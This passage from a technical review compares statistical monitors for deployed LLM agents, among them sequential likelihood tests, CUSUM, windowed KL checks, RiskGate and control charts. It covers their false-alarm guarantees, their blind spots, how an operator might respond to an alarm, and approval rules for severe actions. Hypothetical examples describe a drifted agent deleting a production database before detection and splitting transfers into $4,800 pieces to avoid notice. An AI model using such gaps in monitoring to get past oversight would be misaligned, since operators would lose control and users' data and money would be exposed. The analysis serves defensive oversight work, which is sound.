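The guarantee depends on the registered rate. If that rate is 3% when a normal agent's rate is 2%, the operator accepts an extra 100 bad outcomes per 10,000 tasks before any count toward the limit. If it is below the normal rate, the monitor may revoke a normal agent. Singh also assumes that the operator can trust the outcome records. Every bad outcome counts equally toward the limit, whether it is a misdirected email or an emptied bank account.

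### Fixed windows of recent behaviour

RiskGate, which Marín and Chaudhary (2026) describe in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, compares recent behaviour with the reference instead of accumulating a likelihood ratio. It computes the KL divergence of the last 200 tool calls from the reference distribution, and does the same for the last 300 transaction outcomes. To set each threshold, it simulates 5,000 windows of normal behaviour and finds the divergence that only 0.5% of them exceed. The chance that at least one of the two records triggers a false alarm is then at most about 1%.

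That figure applies to one check. In the running example, the rule for tool calls amounts to raising an alarm when 11 or more of 200 calls are network calls. A normal agent makes that many in 0.25% of windows, and an agent whose behaviour has departed from the reference does so in 66%. If the operator checks once every 200 calls, a normal agent sets off a false alarm about once in 79,000 calls. If the operator checks after every call, as with a sliding window, it sets one off about once in 16,000 calls, and the chance of a false alarm within the first 10,000 is nearly 50%. The operator can correct for this repeated testing by simulating whole streams of calls instead of single windows, and raising the threshold until false alarms are rare enough.

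*RiskGate* then adjusts its thresholds while in use. A learning algorithm tries different settings and receives a penalty for each mistake, twice as large for a false alarm as for a missed anomaly. The simulated 1% therefore does not apply to the thresholds the system ends up using. Marín and Chaudhary leave measuring the system's performance to later work.

A window also discards old evidence, so call 1 has no effect after call 201. A CUSUM keeps that evidence for as long as the sum stays above zero.

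### Predicting the next step

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes a monitor that needs no examples of failure. A small recurrent network learns from healthy runs to predict the record of the next step, which includes a numerical summary of its text, the language model's uncertainty about its words and details of the action. Most of the network's connections stay random, so fitting it takes under two seconds. A CUSUM then adds how surprising each step is, minus a fixed allowance, to a running total that cannot fall below zero.

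Surprise is not a log-likelihood ratio, so neither Lorden's results nor Ville's inequality applies. Dubey instead sets the threshold at a level that only a chosen share of healthy validation runs reached. Sadhuka and colleagues use the same idea but add a margin for sampling error.

False-alarm rates were high in practice. In one comparison, the monitor flagged 11 of 63 healthy runs (17%). At a higher sampling temperature, it flagged 36% of healthy runs, even with a baseline made at that temperature. When Dubey calibrated it on Qwen 2.5 and used it on Llama 3.1, it flagged 75% of healthy runs and could barely distinguish them from failing ones. Recalibrating on Llama runs restored most of its ability to rank them. Each combination of model, tools and settings needs its own baseline.

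Accumulating surprise across steps helped most when a failure lasted. Compared with a method that doesn't accumulate evidence, the monitor detected 9 percentage points more failures when at most three steps remained after the failure began, and 40 points more when at least nine remained. In an outside collection of agent runs, where 61% of failures ended within three steps of starting, the monitor detected 4.8% of failures with false alarms capped at 5%, about as many as random alarms would.

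On the runs with the 17% false-alarm rate, two simple checks outperformed the statistical monitor. One recomputed the agent's stated total from the results its tools had returned, and the other confirmed that the agent had made every call the task required. Together they caught 96% of failures with no false alarms, while the monitor caught 54%. Dubey had written the checks after looking at those failures, so a later batch of 120 runs is a fairer test. There, the checks caught 93% of failures and raised no false alarms on 64 healthy runs. Such checks work only when a program can verify a task's answer, which it can't for many of the tasks agents do.

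### Control charts for groups of agents

*Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* treats a group of agents as one process. At each time point, the researchers put a fixed set of questions to all the agents and reduce the pattern of answers to a number. The chart raises an alarm when that number is more than k standard deviations from its average over a reference window.

For independent normal data with a known mean and standard deviation, a threshold of k = 3 standard deviations would give a false alarm about once in 370 checks, and k = 2 about once in 22. The paper's error analysis requires independent values from one distribution, and the researchers acknowledge that neither their simulations nor real systems meet this condition.

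In one simulation, five agents exchanged answers to 50 questions, and the correct answers to ten of them kept changing. A chart with a fixed reference window raised repeated alarms as the agents learned the new answers. A chart that used the latest 200 time points raised few alarms, but it can detect a lasting shift only until the shift fills its window. The researchers computed each point's coordinate from the whole record, including later data, whereas a live monitor would have to fix its coordinates in advance.

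The table compares what each monitor's false-alarm figure covers.

| Monitor | What the figure limits | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Sadhuka and colleagues | The chance of ever stopping a given successful run | Enough labelled runs that resemble the live ones |
| Singh | The chance of ever revoking a normal agent | A registered rate no lower than the normal one, and reliable outcomes |
| Marín and Chaudhary | The chance of an alarm at one check | A correct reference and fixed thresholds |
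| Dubey | The share of healthy validation runs flagged, with no formal guarantee for new runs | The same model, tools and settings |
| *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* | The chance of an alarm at one check | Independent values from one distribution |

Only the first two guarantee a limit on false alarms that holds over repeated checks. Dubey's threshold also accounts for every step in a run, but has no guarantee for new runs. A 1% limit per run allows up to ten false alarms in 1,000 successful runs, while a 1% limit per deployment allows at most a 1% chance of any false alarm across the deployment.

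### Live use, released tools and proposals

Marín and Chaudhary write that today's agent platforms from Amazon, Microsoft and Google instead control an agent's permissions and access to tools, enforce policies and keep logs. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, for example, checks each action against written authorisation rules, regardless of what the agent did before. *RiskGate* could run on top of such a platform, but Marín and Chaudhary leave that to future work.

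The sequential monitors are at an earlier stage. Sadhuka and colleagues have released theirs as a Python package, and Dubey has published code, recorded runs and an online demonstration. Their published results come from benchmark questions and research tasks, Singh's from sandboxed tasks and simulations, and those in *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* from simulations. *RiskGate* is a Python library without published measurements. Xie argues for sequential monitoring of language models but does not report a case of it. None of these works describes using a sequential test of any kind to monitor an agent while it served real users.

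Medical studies have come closer to live monitoring. The Korean vaccine study applied MaxSPRT to monthly data on real patients, and the San Francisco study of AI-drafted clinical notes analysed records from a working system, although only afterwards.

Singh cites two official documents that cover monitoring in broader terms. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology calls for post-deployment monitoring and for incident response and decommissioning plans. Article 72 of the EU AI Act concerns post-market monitoring of high-risk systems. A statistical monitor could supply evidence for either, but Singh does not claim that the revocation rule would satisfy them.

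### What an alarm should trigger

Xie lists recalibration, a fallback system, an audit, human review and the suspension of a feature as possible responses. Some are much more disruptive than others, and the operator can require stronger evidence for those by setting several thresholds on one running likelihood ratio. In the running example, the operator might ask a reviewer to look at the log when M_n reaches 20, suspend network access at 100 and withdraw the agent at 10,000. By Ville's inequality, a normal agent has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching the first threshold, 1% of reaching the second and 0.01% of reaching the third. An agent that has departed from the reference distribution reaches them after about 112, 172 and 344 calls, ignoring overshoot, so the reviewer gets a warning about 60 calls before the agent loses network access.

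An alarm can also trigger a more expensive check. Dubey simulated a monitor that called a language-model judge only at selected steps, using error rates measured on a real judge. The monitor made 6% as many calls as judging every step would, but detected only 43% as many failures. That is a poor trade-off if missing a failure would do serious harm. The real judge caught only 55% of failures when measured, so its failure to find a problem is weak grounds for dismissing an alarm.

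If the agent's actions so far can be undone, the operator can rerun part of the task. Dubey took 55 failed runs that the checks had flagged, returned each to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts, and let it continue from there. Retrying alone fixed 16% of them. Telling the agent which check had failed, without giving it the right answer, fixed 45% and raised the success rate across all 120 runs in the experiment from 52% to 73%. It broke no correct runs because the checks had flagged only failed ones. A monitor with a 17% false-alarm rate would send many good runs back for repair, and some might come out worse. Retrying also achieves little when the fault is in a tool, because the tool will return the same bad result.

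*RiskGate* tightens its own thresholds when its overall index worsens, and stops the agent when it cannot tighten them further. It never loosens a threshold by itself, so nobody can trick it into doing so, but a false alarm can leave an agent under needless restrictions until a person steps in. Marín and Chaudhary accept this drawback, which seems reasonable for an agent that moves money but less so for one that sorts support tickets.

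Responding to an alarm may also make the monitor's reference out of date. If the operator suspends network access, the agent will stop making network calls and may use other tools more, so the old 2%/98% split no longer describes normal behaviour. Xie notes that a detected change may require the operator to suspend earlier calibration guarantees and rebuild them. Until the operator has a new baseline, they have to rely on review and fixed rules.

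### Actions that need a rule of their own

A stopping time depends only on what has already happened, so a sequential test cannot prevent the action that triggers it. Suppose deleting a production database is 1,000 times as likely under P1 as under P0. One deletion adds 6.9 nats to the log-likelihood ratio and raises the alarm at once, but only after the database has been deleted.

Waiting for evidence from other actions helps only if the test detects the departure before the deletion happens. If an agent that has departed from the reference makes a deletion once in 10,000 calls, and the test takes 187 calls to detect the departure from its network use, there is about a 2% chance that the deletion comes first. Stricter limits on false alarms raise this chance because detection takes longer. With the CUSUM that allows one false alarm per million calls, detection can take about 330 calls, and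 the chance rises to 3%. An operator who cannot accept a 2% chance of losing the database needs a rule that stops the deletion before it runs, for example by refusing it or holding it until a person approves.

A rule that holds a single action for approval needs no estimate of P0 and no earlier evidence. The reviewers' workload depends on how often normal work requires that action. If an approved agent has a good reason to delete a database once in 100,000 calls, and the service makes a million calls a day, reviewers have ten requests a day to review. Holding every network call would give them 20,000. Such rules therefore suit rare, severe actions, while accumulating evidence works better for common actions that each do little harm.

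Some severe acts consist of several mild ones. Marín and Chaudhary give the example of five transfers of $4,800 to the same account, each small enough to avoid attention. *RiskGate* has a separate component that compares planned sequences with known patterns and can block the next step. In their worked example, the overall index stayed in its healthy range throughout, but the pattern rule stopped the final transfer. A bank could get a similar result by capping the total an agent may send to one account in a day.

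Refused actions are also evidence. Suppose an approved agent attempts a forbidden action on 0.1% of its calls, usually by mistake, and one whose behaviour has departed from the reference distribution does so on 1%. Each refused attempt adds 2.3 nats to S_n, so three within the first 250 calls are enough to raise an alarm at an alpha of 1%, even though the agent carried out none of them.
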